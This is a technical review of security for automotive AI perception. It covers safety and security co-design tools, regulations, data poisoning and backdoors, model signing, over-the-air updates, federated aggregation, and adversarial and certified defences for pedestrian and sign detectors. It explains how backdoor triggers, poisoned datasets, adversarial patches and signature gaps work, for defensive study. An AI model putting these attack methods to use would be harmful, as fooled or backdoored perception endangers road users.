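Every pattern adds parts that can themselves break or come under attack. *Automating Safety and Security Co-Design through Semantically-Rich Architecture Patterns* (Dantas and Nigam, 2021) presents SafSecPat, a tool that looks for such side effects. Engineers describe the system and its hazards as logical facts, and the tool applies rules to recommend patterns and derive their consequences. The worked example is again the headlamp system from the standard, which has no learned components.

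A body control unit passes the driver's commands to the headlamps' power switch over a CAN bus. A gateway connects this bus to the diagnostic port and to the navigation unit, which has Bluetooth and mobile connections. The most serious hazard is that the headlamps go out during a drive at night.

The tool recommended a safety pattern, the dual self-checking pair, to guard against computing errors in the body control unit. Two identical components each compute the output, and a fault detector compares the results. If they differ, a backup pair with a different design takes over. If the backup pair's results also differ, the system switches to a safe state.

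The pattern keeps the lamps working after one error, but an attacker could now target the fault detectors. To see whether this threat is real, the tool works out which parts an attacker can reach:

- An attacker can reach any hardware that has a public interface.
- If an attacker can reach a piece of hardware, and a component on it writes to a bus, the attacker can reach the bus.
- If an attacker can reach a bus, and a component on some hardware reads from it, the attacker can reach that hardware.

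These rules produce a path from the Bluetooth interface to the navigation unit, over one bus to the gateway, and over another to the body control unit, so the threat to the new fault detectors is real. The tool had already derived six threats from the original failures, one for each combination of three public interfaces and two targets. It recommended a firewall between the gateway and the bus that serves the headlamps to block the route for all six. Dantas and Nigam expect the same firewall to protect the fault detectors.

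The firewall itself introduces a possible failure because it may block a legitimate message, such as a software update sent over Bluetooth in this system. Dantas and Nigam judge that this may do no harm, because the lamps work without outside input. The same failure would be serious on a connection that carries safety-relevant data, such as one between a pedestrian detector and the planner.

Engineers could protect against a faulty firewall by adding a second one from a different team and comparing the two outputs. That would add parts and require another analysis. Dantas and Nigam let the safety and security engineers decide when to stop. These engineers must review the consequences by hand until they agree.

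The tool speeds up the search. In an industrial case with eight faults, it computed all possible solutions in about ten minutes. Its answers still depend on what engineers enter. In the published example, Dantas and Nigam describe the night-time hazard as having medium exposure, but their code uses the next higher class. Under ISO 26262, the standard for functional safety in vehicles, that change would raise the hazard from level C to D, the highest. The recommended pattern suits both levels, so the error made no difference here, but it could in a system where the two levels called for different patterns.

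The headlamp system also has a camera that detects oncoming cars so that the lamps can switch to low beam. The tool recommended adding a monitor that shuts down the camera function when its output looks implausible. The tool found no threat to this monitor because no path connects it to a public interface. That is correct for attacks over the car's network, but anyone on the road can put something in front of the lens.

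An engineer could correct this by marking the camera as public. The tool still could not place a firewall, because its rule requires a CAN bus on the attack path, and light reaches the lens without crossing one. The monitor also offers limited protection. Dantas and Nigam cite an estimate from older work on military and aviation electronics that plausibility checks detect about 95 percent of failures. That estimate covers random faults, but an attacker would look for an output that is wrong but plausible, such as one showing an empty road.

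### What the rules require

UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition for selling cars in the markets that apply it, including the European Union and Japan. A manufacturer must have a certified system for managing cybersecurity. For each vehicle type, it must also show the approval authority that it has assessed the risks, taken proportionate measures and tested them. ISO/SAE 21434 is voluntary, but manufacturers commonly use its threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) to assess these risks.

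An annex to the regulation lists threats and mitigations. Manufacturers must apply the mitigations relevant to the risks they have found, or another suitable measure if a listed one is insufficient. Most entries concern communication, software updates and access to data. One of the closest to an attack on perception is manipulating the information a sensor collects, for example by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor. The corresponding mitigation is to prevent and detect unauthorised access, which would not stop someone from wearing a jacket printed with a pattern that misleads the perception system.

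The annex does not list adversarial examples or set a level of robustness against them, but the manufacturer still has to treat every risk that its own assessment identifies. If the analyst does not think of the attack, it will be missing from the TARA, and the file will contain no untreated risk for the authority to question.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. It gives guidance on data, development, testing and monitoring, and calls for the manufacturer to argue that the risk from errors and weaknesses in the AI is acceptably low. It mainly addresses unintended errors, so it complements a security analysis but does not replace one. The specification is voluntary and has no legal force of its own.

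The EU's AI Act of 2024 has the most explicit wording. Article 15 requires measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial examples in high-risk AI systems. The article does not apply directly to vehicles covered by the EU's type-approval laws. Instead, the Act amends those laws so that the European Commission must take the requirements into account when it writes detailed rules for AI safety components in vehicles, and the requirements bind carmakers only through those rules.

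None of these four documents requires a manufacturer to use a particular security pattern for a learned component. Regulation 155 comes closest with its mitigations, such as verifying the authenticity of messages, but these are general aims that several patterns could meet. Safety engineers have more guidance because ISO 26262 includes a collection of known patterns, as Dantas and Nigam note.

This freedom means the manufacturer must justify its choice, and a research analysis may not be enough to do so. For their pedestrian detector, Zhang and colleagues list the EU's data protection regulation, ISO 26262 and a standard on the safety of intended functions, but neither Regulation 155 nor ISO/SAE 21434. Their matrix also has no attack paths or feasibility ratings, so a carmaker would have to add them to use it for approval.

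### Arguing that the choice is good enough

The manufacturer justifies its choice of pattern in an assurance case, a structured argument that evidence supports a claim about the system. ISO/SAE 21434 calls for an assurance case for security, known as a cybersecurity case. The argument starts with a broad claim, divides it into narrower ones, and attaches evidence such as test results to each. It should also state the assumptions it depends on.

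The argument for Message Authentication is fairly simple. The claim is that nobody on the car's network can change the obstacle list without the planner detecting it. The evidence includes the known strength of the signature scheme, tests of the software and a review of how the company handles its keys. The argument fails if an attacker obtains a private key, so one of its assumptions is that the keys are protected.

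No comparable argument can show that nobody can hide from the pedestrian detector, because tests cover a limited number of prints and an attacker can design another. Tests could support only a claim limited to stated alterations, attackers and model versions. The argument would also need a separate branch about what the car does when the detector misses someone anyway.

Patterns can make such arguments easier to build because they already include part of the reasoning. Dantas and Nigam describe earlier work that treats a pattern as a contract, in which the promised properties hold only if the stated assumptions do. For the dual self-checking pair, they list three assumptions: the two pairs have independent designs, the pairs run on dedicated hardware, and engineers have verified the fault detectors.

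A team could meet all three with pedestrian detectors and still have a weak case. The two models in each pair are identical, so given the same image of the woman in the jacket, both would miss her. The fault detector would detect no disagreement, and the backup pair would never take over. Even if it did, the print might fool it too, despite its different design. The pattern protects against computer miscalculations, but the case would wrongly claim that it also protects against inputs that fool the model.

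Similarly, the evidence for a control can fail to show that the control does what its definition says. Zhang and colleagues define SC-4, input validation, as detecting and rejecting malicious data before the system processes it. In their experiment, they count two training techniques as implementations of this control. One mixes patches from different training images, and the other ends training once results on separate validation images stop improving. Both may make a model less sensitive to poisoned data, but neither rejects an input. Test results for these techniques could support a claim about the trained model's accuracy after poisoning, but not the claim implied by the control's name, that the car recognises and discards manipulated images.

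## How are training data, models and updates kept from tampering?

Before a pedestrian detector runs in a customer's car, recording cars collect video, labellers mark the pedestrians in it, engineers train the model, and a server sends the model to the fleet. An attacker can interfere at any of these steps, and each one needs a different security pattern.

### From the road to the training set

Training data first changes hands when the car sends recordings to the manufacturer's data store. Gupta and Passerone warn that an attacker who intercepts data during collection can poison it. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) proposes blocking tampering with cryptography instead of searching the dataset for poison. In a fleet, the camera's computer could compute each recording's hash, a short fingerprint that changes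 if any byte changes, and sign it with a secret key stored in the car. The data store would reject any recording without a valid signature.

Zhang and colleagues note that EU data protection law calls for anonymising images of public spaces. Blurring a face changes the file, so the original signature no longer matches. The blurring program therefore has to verify the original, sign the new version and record which original it came from. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* applies a standard for signed media histories to datasets and models. This approach requires the manufacturer to manage a key in every recording car and exclude older or purchased data that has no recorded history.

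Recording where data came from does not help if an attacker staged the scene. Kiribuchi and colleagues list a form of poisoning in which the attacker places a trigger pattern in the physical world for sensors to record. If someone attaches the trigger to a parked van, the camera records it and signs the recording correctly. A backdoor usually needs a wrong label as well, but some systems, such as the VLPD detector, label images automatically. An attacker who fools the labelling model from the street might get a wrong label into the training data without altering any files.

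Human labellers can also corrupt the data. *Machine learning principles*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, recommends vetting labellers according to the harm that mislabelling could do, or dividing the dataset so that nobody handles all of it. It also recommends restricting access to the training environment, logging changes, and keeping earlier versions of the dataset. If 50 labellers have equal shares, a dishonest one can corrupt at most 2 percent of the labels, which may still be enough for a backdoor. Having two people label each image independently would make the attack harder but double the work.

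### Screening for poisoned samples

Zhang and colleagues' policy puts all training data through three checks: a statistical search for anomalies, a comparison with a "golden dataset" of verified clean samples, and an automated scan for adversarial patterns. The golden dataset is at least 10 percent as large as the training data, a figure for which Zhang and colleagues cite a 2017 paper on certified defences against poisoning. If new data deviate from the golden dataset by more than a set threshold, the system quarantines them and two engineers review them.

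For ten million images, the golden dataset would contain one million. Verifying them at 30 seconds per image would take more than 8,000 hours.

The reviewers must also be able to recognise poisoned images. If an attacker has poisoned 1,000 of the ten million images and the manufacturer draws the golden dataset at random, it will include about 100 of them. Any that the reviewers miss become part of the standard for clean data.

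Some poisoned data is easy to spot, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, where the attack moved pedestrian labels onto objects such as trees and streetlights. Newer attacks are designed to be less conspicuous and to avoid producing outliers, so a search for outliers is poorly suited to detecting them. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) describes backdoors in segmentation models, which assign every pixel to a class such as road or pedestrian. The attacker tries to preserve the overall distribution of the data, and the trigger can be a printed sticker that makes the model erase a pedestrian. *Advancing Security in Software-Defined Vehicles* (2025) reports that attackers can use image generators to create poisoned datasets in which a visual style serves as the trigger.

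The NCSC advises using untrusted data only as a last resort, because techniques for detecting poisoned data are "mainly tested in academia". Screening can therefore supplement trusted sources but is a weak substitute for them.

### Pretrained models and the training run

A team that starts from another party's model inherits any backdoor in it. Zhang and colleagues require every external model to pass security validation before use. In an example from the NCSC, researchers altered a language model to produce false output and uploaded it to a public hub, disguised as a clean version of a popular model. Checking the publisher's signature can expose such a fake. Scanners can also look for malicious code in the model file, since some formats allow code to run when the file is loaded.

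A bill of materials lists the components of a piece of software, which helps the manufacturer find every product that contains a bad model. According to *Agentic process evidence* (2026), such a list does not record how a change came about or whether a person reviewed it. It also cannot reveal a backdoor that the model's publisher missed.

Further training can introduce a backdoor even if the original model was clean. *BadDreamer* (2026) describes an attack on video world models, which predict how a traffic scene will develop. The attacker adds a small fraction of poisoned videos to the data a developer uses to adapt the model. When the trigger appears, the model predicts a clear road, and the car's path planner takes no evasive action. The attacker never changes the driving-action labels, so inspecting only those labels would not reveal the attack. The attack is also designed to pass tests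 on clean data, and the developer in this scenario mainly runs such tests.

To make training traceable, Zhang and colleagues require each model to have a signed record of its dataset versions, training settings and computing infrastructure. A data scientist and a security engineer must both approve each model version, and the history is kept in a log that nobody can alter. Ordinary software already has tools for this, such as in-toto, which uses signed statements about the work done at each step of a production process. A verifier can use these to check that the expected steps produced the file.

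The main difficulty is recording every step, because one omission breaks the chain linking a model to its training data. The record identifies the data but doesn't show that they were clean. It is most useful if someone later finds poisoned data in a batch of recordings, because the manufacturer can then look up every model trained on that batch.

### What a model signature covers

A model usually consists of several files, including the weights (the numbers learned in training) and configuration files. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, present a format that covers them all with one signature. The signing program hashes each file F₁ to Fₖ and signs the list of hashes:

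M = [H(F₁), …, H(Fₖ)], s = Sign(private key, M)

The recipient checks the signature s with the matching public key, then recomputes the hashes and compares them with M. If one byte of any file has changed, the comparison fails.

The list of signed files has to be complete. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that succeeds when a developer signs only some files, such as the weights, and leaves templates and metadata open to change. Signing the whole bundle and verifying it when the model runs prevents the attack. A pedestrian detector has a similar weakness if an unsigned configuration file sets the confidence threshold for reporting a person. Raising that threshold from 0.5 to 0.99 could make the detector miss many pedestrians, while the signature on the weights stayed valid.

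*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing as early as possible. If a company signs a model only at publication, an insider could alter it between training and signing. The paper also says that signing does not guarantee a model's performance or robustness. If a detector was trained on poisoned images, its signature proves only that nobody has changed the model since it was signed.

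A developer can attach further signed claims, for example about test scores or training data. These claims are as reliable as the person or system that makes them. In June 2025, Maruseac and colleagues were still planning to add training-data sources and other details to the format.

Model producers have begun to sign their models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has signed all the models it publishes in its catalogue since March 2025. Recipients are less consistent about checking signatures. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), a study of how servers load models, found that operators still had to set up signature checks on downloads by hand.

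Engineers often quantize a model, storing its weights with fewer bits so that it runs faster. This creates another gap, because the result is a new file that the original signature does not cover. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded collections of quantized language models on the Hugging Face hub. None recorded enough about the conversion for an outsider to repeat it and check the result. When Liu and Tsai supplied missing settings for four of these collections, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly.

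Signing the quantized file identifies who made it, but only repeating the conversion can show that it is a faithful copy of the original. Liu and Tsai also tried a statistical comparison that tolerates small differences, but a targeted edit evaded it. A carmaker that quantizes its own detector can check the file more easily than users of a public hub can, because it can record every setting and have a second team repeat the conversion.

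### Delivery to the car

The finished model now has to reach the vehicle. *zk-ScalHard* (2026) calls Uptane, a framework introduced in 2016, the current industry standard for secure updates over the air. Uptane divides the signing among four roles, so that one stolen key does not necessarily compromise the whole system. The Uptane standard assigns them as follows:

| Role | What it signs |
|---|---|
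| Root | The public keys of all roles, and their revocation |
| Targets | The hash and size of each file |
| Snapshot | Which files belong to the same release |
| Timestamp | Whether anything new is available |

A learned component such as a detector may depend on a particular configuration file or version of the tracking software. Without the snapshot, an attacker could combine genuine files from different releases that don't work together.

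Uptane also uses two servers, one that holds the files and another, called the director, that sends each car instructions on what to install. *ASSURED* (2018) explains that, inside the vehicle, a primary control unit collects a signed statement from each unit about its current software and sends these statements in one report. It then downloads the update, verifies it and distributes it. Units with little computing power check only the director's instructions, which leaves them more exposed if someone takes over the director. The report also grows with the number of units, which *zk-ScalHard* identifies as a burden on bandwidth and verification time.

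A signature alone cannot stop a rollback attack, in which someone installs an old but genuine version with a known weakness, because the old signature is still valid. The car also has to check that the version is recent. *Secure OTA Software Updates in Connected Vehicles* (2019) cites two studies that found Uptane open to this attack because the car did not verify enough during installation. That finding predates version 2.1.0 of the Uptane standard.

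*Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates* (2025) mentions a simulated attack in which researchers put malicious firmware onto Uptane's servers. It also proves mathematically that updates sent through another framework, UniSUF, come from the right source, arrive unchanged, stay confidential and are not outdated, even if an attacker controls the network. A poisoned detector that the manufacturer sends by mistake would still satisfy all four properties.

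The last check happens when the car starts, and SECPAT's start-up pattern can then detect a swapped model file. An attacker who can replace a gateway's firmware, as in the hacks behind SECPAT, might also be able to replace a model. CoSAI recommends verifying a model immediately before loading it into memory. The computer has to read the whole file to do this, which would take two seconds for a two-gigabyte model at one gigabyte per second. The check doesn't detect changes made in memory after loading.

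### Staged release, rollback and safe-mode models

Zhang and colleagues require the manufacturer to release a new model in stages and validate its performance at each stage. A company might first update 1 percent of its cars and compare their behaviour with the rest. This limits the damage from ordinary faults, but when the update fixes a known weakness, the other 99 percent must wait for the fix. A staged release is also unlikely to expose a backdoor, because the trigger may never appear during the trial.

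If engineers suspect that a model is compromised, the policy requires reverting immediately to the last verified secure version. This conflicts with protection against rollback attacks, because a car that rejects old software would also reject that version. The manufacturer can avoid the conflict by reissuing the old model with a new version number and signature.

The older version may have the same backdoor. If poisoned recordings entered the dataset a year ago, every model trained since could have learned from them. The signed training record shows which models predate the poisoned batch. A model that old may lack a year of improvements, so the manufacturer has to weigh the suspected backdoor against the older model's known errors.

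For emergencies, the policy also calls for "safe mode" models, prepared in advance, that favor security over performance. Zhang and colleagues do not specify how to build one or how the car should drive with it. A safe-mode model trained on the same data could contain the same backdoor. A car without a network connection can use the model only if it is already installed.

Most of these policies are proposals that Zhang and colleagues did not test:

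| Policy | Main requirements | Tested? |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Signed training record, approval by two people, vetting of pretrained models | No |
| Data validation | Screening, quarantine, golden dataset of at least 10 percent | No |
| Robustness testing | At least 80 percent of baseline performance under set attacks | They ran the attacks on the detector |
| Monitoring | Alerts for unusual behaviour, with separate baselines for city and highway | Computing cost only |
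| Access and deployment | Limits on queries, no direct access to weights, staged release | No |
| Incident response | Rollback, safe-mode models, analysis afterwards | No |
| Audit | Regular security audits, quarterly review of trade-offs | No |

Researchers tested four training techniques against poisoning: mixing image patches, stopping training early, adversarial training, and distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. Combining them reduced the number of missed pedestrians when the attacker had displaced labels. That attack used no trigger, so the result does not show whether these techniques remove a backdoor.

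Monitoring used an extra 2.3 gigabytes of memory and 12 to 15 percent more processor cycles. Zhang and colleagues also report that input validation delays each image by 5 to 8 milliseconds. But the two techniques they count as input validation work only during training, so they cannot cause that delay.

Some of the rules suit an online service better than a car. Limiting the number of queries makes it harder to steal a model through a web interface, but a pedestrian detector has to process every camera image. Someone who buys the car can also try to extract the weights from its computer. Zhang and colleagues' requirement for trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor, is more relevant to that threat.

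### When the fleet trains the model together

Manufacturers can also leave the recordings in the cars and collect only locally trained updates, which is called federated learning. This protects privacy only partially. Sellami, Bueno Momčilović and colleagues, in *Interaction Patterns for Regulatory Compliance in Federated Learning*, warn that participants can reverse engineer the shared models.

Secure aggregation, introduced earlier, hides the individual updates from the server. In a common design, every pair of cars agrees on a secret random number. One car adds it to its update, and the other subtracts it. If uᵢ is the update from car i, and rᵢⱼ is the secret that cars i and j share, car i sends

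yᵢ = uᵢ + Σ rᵢⱼ (for j > i) − Σ rⱼᵢ (for j < i)

Each secret appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so all of them cancel when the server adds the messages:

Σ yᵢ = Σ uᵢ

Suppose three cars have the updates 2, 3 and 4, and the secrets are r₁₂ = 5, r₁₃ = −1 and r₂₃ = 7. The cars send 6, 5 and −2. These add up to 9, as do the original updates. A real system does this for every weight and uses arithmetic that wraps around at a large number, so each message on its own looks random.

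If the third car is malicious and uses 40 instead of 4, it sends 34 and the total becomes 45. The server can see that the total has changed but not which car changed it. In ordinary federated learning, the server could compare the three updates and discard the outlier. With thousands of cars, a smaller manipulation may not be noticeable even in the total. Signing the messages would prove which cars sent them, but not that the cars had not manipulated their updates.

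The protocol also scales poorly to a large fleet. Sharing a secret between every pair of 1,000 cars requires 499,500 secrets. If a car loses its connection partway through, its secrets no longer cancel, and the other cars have to help the server remove them.

Designers can recover some protection against poisoning by having the server add up the updates in small groups and compare the group totals, but smaller groups reveal more about each driver. Cars could instead attach a cryptographic proof that their update is within a size limit. A limit of 10 would block the jump from 4 to 40, but every car would have to do more computing. An attacker who controlled many cars could still keep each update under the limit and push them all in the same direction.

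## Can the perception model itself be made harder to fool?

A pedestrian detector that nobody has tampered with can still miss a woman whose jacket is printed with a pattern designed to fool it. To make the model harder to fool, engineers can train it on attacks, clean each image before the model processes it, or design the computation so that a small patch of the image can't determine the output. Research on such defences is plentiful, but most of it isn't about vehicles. *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems* (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, 2025) reviewed 237 papers, including 115 on defences, of which only 33 dealt specifically with autonomous systems.

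### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights until the loss, a measure of how wrong its answers are, is low on average over the training images. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst permitted alteration of each image instead:

min over w of E[ max L(f_w(x + δ), y) ], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here w stands for the weights, L for the loss, x for an image and y for its correct label. The budget ε limits the alteration δ, usually by capping the change to any one pixel.

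Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network in reasonable time, so the training program approximates it with a search known as projected gradient descent (PGD). Zhang and colleagues use this loop for each batch of images:

1. Start from the unaltered image.
2. Calculate the gradient, which shows how the loss would respond if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker.
3. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
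4. Bring back any pixel that has moved further than ε from its original value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.
6. Update the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, then take the next batch.

The search has to run again for every batch, because an alteration that fooled the model before a weight update may not fool it afterward. A search with ten repetitions needs ten gradient calculations per batch, and the update needs one more, so training takes roughly eleven times as long.

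The model learns to resist only the kind of alteration used in training. A small ε allows a faint change to every pixel, but the jacket makes a large change to a few pixels, so it falls outside the permitted set. Other attacks are even further outside that set. Gupta and Passerone describe researchers who used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, which a classifier misidentified as 80 km/h. Another team made patches that activate only in a car's headlights. An engineer could add simulated patches or reflections to the training loop, but only for attacks she had already thought of. Training does not prove the model safe even within the permitted set, because the harmful alteration PGD finds is not necessarily the worst one.

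### Cleaning the image and distilling the model

Input cleaning processes the image before it reaches the model and doesn't change the model itself. Median blurring, for example, replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. In a neighbourhood of nine pixels, this removes a single altered pixel, but if five are altered, the change can survive.

Bit-depth reduction rounds brightness values to fewer levels. If it reduces 256 levels to eight, each new level covers 32 of the old ones. When an attacker changes a pixel from 140 to 148, both values round to the same level, so the change disappears. But a change from 125 to 133 crosses a boundary between levels, and rounding increases the difference from 8 to 32.

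Randomisation resizes, pads or adds noise to the image differently each time, so the attacker cannot predict exactly what the model will receive. A diffusion model, which generates realistic images by removing noise step by step, can redraw the whole image to try to remove the attacker's alteration, but it may also redraw real details incorrectly.

Distillation usually involves training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. It aims to produce a smoother model, whose answers change less when the input changes slightly. But smoothness can mislead a tester, because an attack that follows the gradient makes little progress when the gradient is close to zero, even though a harmful alteration may still exist.

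### A defended pedestrian detector

Zhang and colleagues combined several of these methods to protect VLPD, the pedestrian detector from their threat analysis. They used CityPersons, a collection of street images from 27 German cities, with 2,975 images for training and 500 for validation.

Their poisoning attack gave each pedestrian label a 10 percent chance of moving to another object. They also ran two attacks on the finished model. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step along the gradient:

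x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L)

They set ε to 0.03, which is about 8 of 256 brightness levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The other attack, DeepFool, repeatedly estimates the smallest change that would push an image across the model's decision boundary, then goes slightly further.

The defence combined image mixing, early stopping, adversarial training with a budget of 0.02, and distillation. The researchers measured the result by the log-average miss rate. A detector can miss fewer pedestrians if it also reports doubtful ones, but it will then produce more false detections. The metric therefore takes the miss rate at nine levels of false detections per image, f₁ to f₉, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 1, and computes the geometric mean:

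laMR = exp( (1/9) Σ ln MR(fᵢ) )

With two levels, and miss rates of 40 and 10 percent, the log-average would be 20 percent, while the ordinary average would be 25. A car runs at a single setting, so a log-average miss rate of 10 percent doesn't mean that it would miss one pedestrian in ten.

The table shows the results in percent. The standard setting includes pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall and at least 65 percent visible. In the other setting, pedestrians are 25 to 65 percent visible.

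| Attack | Standard, undefended | Standard, defended | Mostly hidden, undefended | Mostly hidden, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9 | 11.4 | 39.8 | 41.2 |
| Poisoning | 21.7 | 12.8 | 48.2 | 44.7 |
| FGSM | 35.6 | 14.9 | 61.4 | 45.2 |
| DeepFool | 38.4 | 18.1 | 56.8 | 48.3 |
| Poisoning and FGSM | 46.2 | 17.6 | 58.7 | 47.1 |
| Poisoning and DeepFool | 52.5 | 18.6 | 63.3 | 49.2 |
| FGSM and DeepFool | 61.4 | 22.8 | 75.1 | 52.1 |

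In the standard setting, the defence more than halved the miss rate under every attack except poisoning alone, but raised it by 1.5 percentage points when there was no attack. It helped less with partly hidden pedestrians, such as someone stepping out from behind a parked van. Even with the defence, the miss rate for these pedestrians under attack was between 45 and 52 percent.

The team's security policy sets an 80 percent performance threshold but does not define performance, so whether the detector meets it depends on the measure used. Under FGSM, the defended detector's miss rate rises by about half, from 9.9 to 14.9 percent. If performance means 100 minus the miss rate, the detector keeps 94 percent of the baseline.

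Adversarial training with early stopping sometimes matched or beat the full combination of defences. Distillation alone did much worse, with a miss rate of about 40 percent when the attacker had poisoned 15 percent of the labels, compared with 22 percent for the full combination.

How much the defence raises the miss rate is also uncertain. In a separate set of training runs, the undefended model settled at a miss rate of 11.3 percent, and the model with an adversarial training budget of 0.02 settled at 16.35 percent. Doubling the budget raised this to 23.65 percent. The gap of about 5 points at 0.02 is more than three times the gap in the table. The two experiments used different early-stopping settings, but Zhang and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

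They also report that adversarially trained models take 47 milliseconds per image instead of 39. This is odd because adversarial training changes the values of the weights but not the number of calculations. The extra time may come from something else in the defended system.

The biggest weakness is the choice of attacks. The account of the experiment describes no adaptive attack, and the tests don't include PGD, the stronger attack that the team used during training. The account also doesn't specify whether the FGSM gradients came from the defended model or the undefended one. If they came from the undefended one, the attack targeted a model that the car would no longer use.

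The experiment altered test images only digitally, so it provides no evidence about printed jackets. It used one detector and one dataset, so it is unclear whether the gains would carry over to other models or cities. It also tested only the detector, not the full driving system.

### Stop signs and the distance to the car ahead

In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested Supercombo, the model that OpenPilot uses to estimate the distance to the vehicle ahead. OpenPilot is a driver-assistance system from Comma.ai that people use on the road. The researchers digitally altered the part of each frame that showed the vehicle ahead in recorded driving videos. They also tested YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, on images of stop signs.

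Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, was the most damaging attack on distance estimates. When the vehicle ahead was within 20 metres, the model overestimated the distance by 34.45 metres on average. The model handled random noise much better, with an average error of only 0.30 metres. The table shows how the defences changed the average error under Auto-PGD. A negative number means that the model underestimated the distance.

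| Defence | Error at 0–20 m | Error at 60–80 m | Added time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.45 m | 8.49 m | None |
| Median blurring | 25.57 m | 2.20 m | About 20 ms |
| Bit-depth reduction | 28.87 m | 0.94 m | About 20 ms |
| Randomisation | 5.04 m | −21.25 m | About 20 ms |
| Diffusion model | 4.98 m | −3.77 m | 1–2 s |
| Adversarial training on mixed attacks | 5.84 m | 1.47 m | None |

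Randomisation worked well at close range but made distant vehicles seem more than 20 metres too close, which could cause needless braking. The diffusion model was accurate at close range but far too slow, since a car at 45 mph travels 20 to 40 metres while the model cleans one image.

Adversarial training looks like the best compromise, but under random noise the retrained model underestimated distances of 60 to 80 metres by 43.04 metres on average. Chen and colleagues see this as a trade-off for improving the model at close range. However, the same model's average error at that distance stayed below 1.5 metres under the other attacks, so the 43.04-metre figure is an outlier and the measurement should be repeated. Overestimates and underestimates also cancel out in these averages, so an average can be near zero even when individual errors are large in both directions.

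On stop signs, training a model against one attack made it worse against another. Chen and colleagues retrained YOLOv8 on images from RP₂, a method for designing stickers that work from different distances and angles, and then tested it against a different attack, FGSM. The retrained model scored 40.78 on mAP50, a measure of detection accuracy with a maximum of 100, while the original model scored 72.65 under the same attack. The training method may explain this, since they describe using a fixed set of 416 attacked images instead of searching for new alterations as the weights changed. A model can learn to recognise the peculiarities of such a set without becoming robust in general.

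The undefended detector scored 70.49 under random noise but 95.09 under Auto-PGD. Auto-PGD searches for harmful alterations, so it should do at least as much damage as random noise of the same strength. Chen and colleagues suggest that it had little effect because the model only had to recognise one class of object, but the search may also have failed, or the random noise may have been stronger. Whichever explanation is right, a defence's high score against Auto-PGD on stop signs is weak evidence that the defence works.

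The attack images also appear to have been ready before the researchers applied the defences. The paper describes no attempt to recompute an attack against the retrained model or to design one that still works after blurring.

### What a patch certificate guarantees

A certified defence proves a limit on how bad the model's answer could get under any patch in a defined set, instead of relying on test results. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) describes such a defence as two procedures, one that produces the answer and another that calculates this limit. The proof holds whatever the attacker prints on the patch, so a cleverer attack cannot break it unless the patch violates the proof's assumptions.

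Many of these defences cover parts of the image with masks. If a mask hides the whole patch, the rest of the image contains nothing from the attacker. Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, assume that the defender knows the patch's size but not its position. With masks of width M, a patch of width p and a square image of width W, a simple grid needs this many masks to cover every position:

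n = ⌈W / (M − p)⌉²

For a 224-pixel image, a 32-pixel patch and 100-pixel masks, n is 16. With 64-pixel masks, which hide less of the scene, n rises to 49.

PatchCleanser, an earlier method, applies these masks in pairs. It certifies an image x if the model gives the correct label under every pair:

f(x ⊙ M₁ ⊙ M₂) = y for all masks M₁ and M₂

The symbol ⊙ means that the mask blanks out its part of the image. Suppose an attacker adds a patch. One of the masks hides it, and with that mask in place, the model predicts y whatever the second mask covers. If the first mask misses the patch, the model may predict a wrong label, but one of the second masks will hide the patch, and the model will then predict y. Therefore, only the correct label, y, can be predicted under every second mask, and the system returns that label.

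Sixteen masks make 256 ordered pairs, which is a lot of computation for one image. Lyu and colleagues use a single round in which several overlapping masks cover each possible patch position. Covering every position twice would take 28 masks in this example. They report certified accuracy up to 13.4 percent higher than PatchCleanser's in tests with patches covering up to 3 percent of the image.

These certificates normally apply to clean test images. They show that a patch would not have changed the model's answer, but an image captured on the road may already contain one. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that earlier masking methods cannot certify an image once a patch has fooled the model, because hiding the patch changes the answer and the certificate requires all the answers to agree. Its own method uses up to four masks at a time to certify such images as well, but assumes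 that each image contains at most one patch of limited size.

They tested it on ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, using images of 224 by 224 pixels:

| Patch size | Share of the image | Correct on clean images | Correct and certified on clean images | Correct and certified after a patch had fooled the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 pixels | 0.5% | 81.3% | 57.8% | 35.1% |
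| 32 × 32 pixels | 2.0% | 81.3% | 39.5% | 24.8% |

With the larger patch, the method could certify fewer than half of its correct answers on clean images. It did better on an easier dataset with only ten classes, where it was correct and certified for 89.6 percent of clean images at the same patch size. Speed is another obstacle, since certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation images took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds each.

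The guarantee would not cover the printed jacket, because a mask has to be larger than the patch, and one large enough to hide the jacket would also hide most of the woman wearing it. Reflected sunlight causes the same problem because it can spread over a whole sign. A certificate also guarantees only that the answer is stable, so if the model misreads a clean sign, the system can certify the mistake. These experiments used classifiers, which give the whole image one label, but a car needs to know where each object is.

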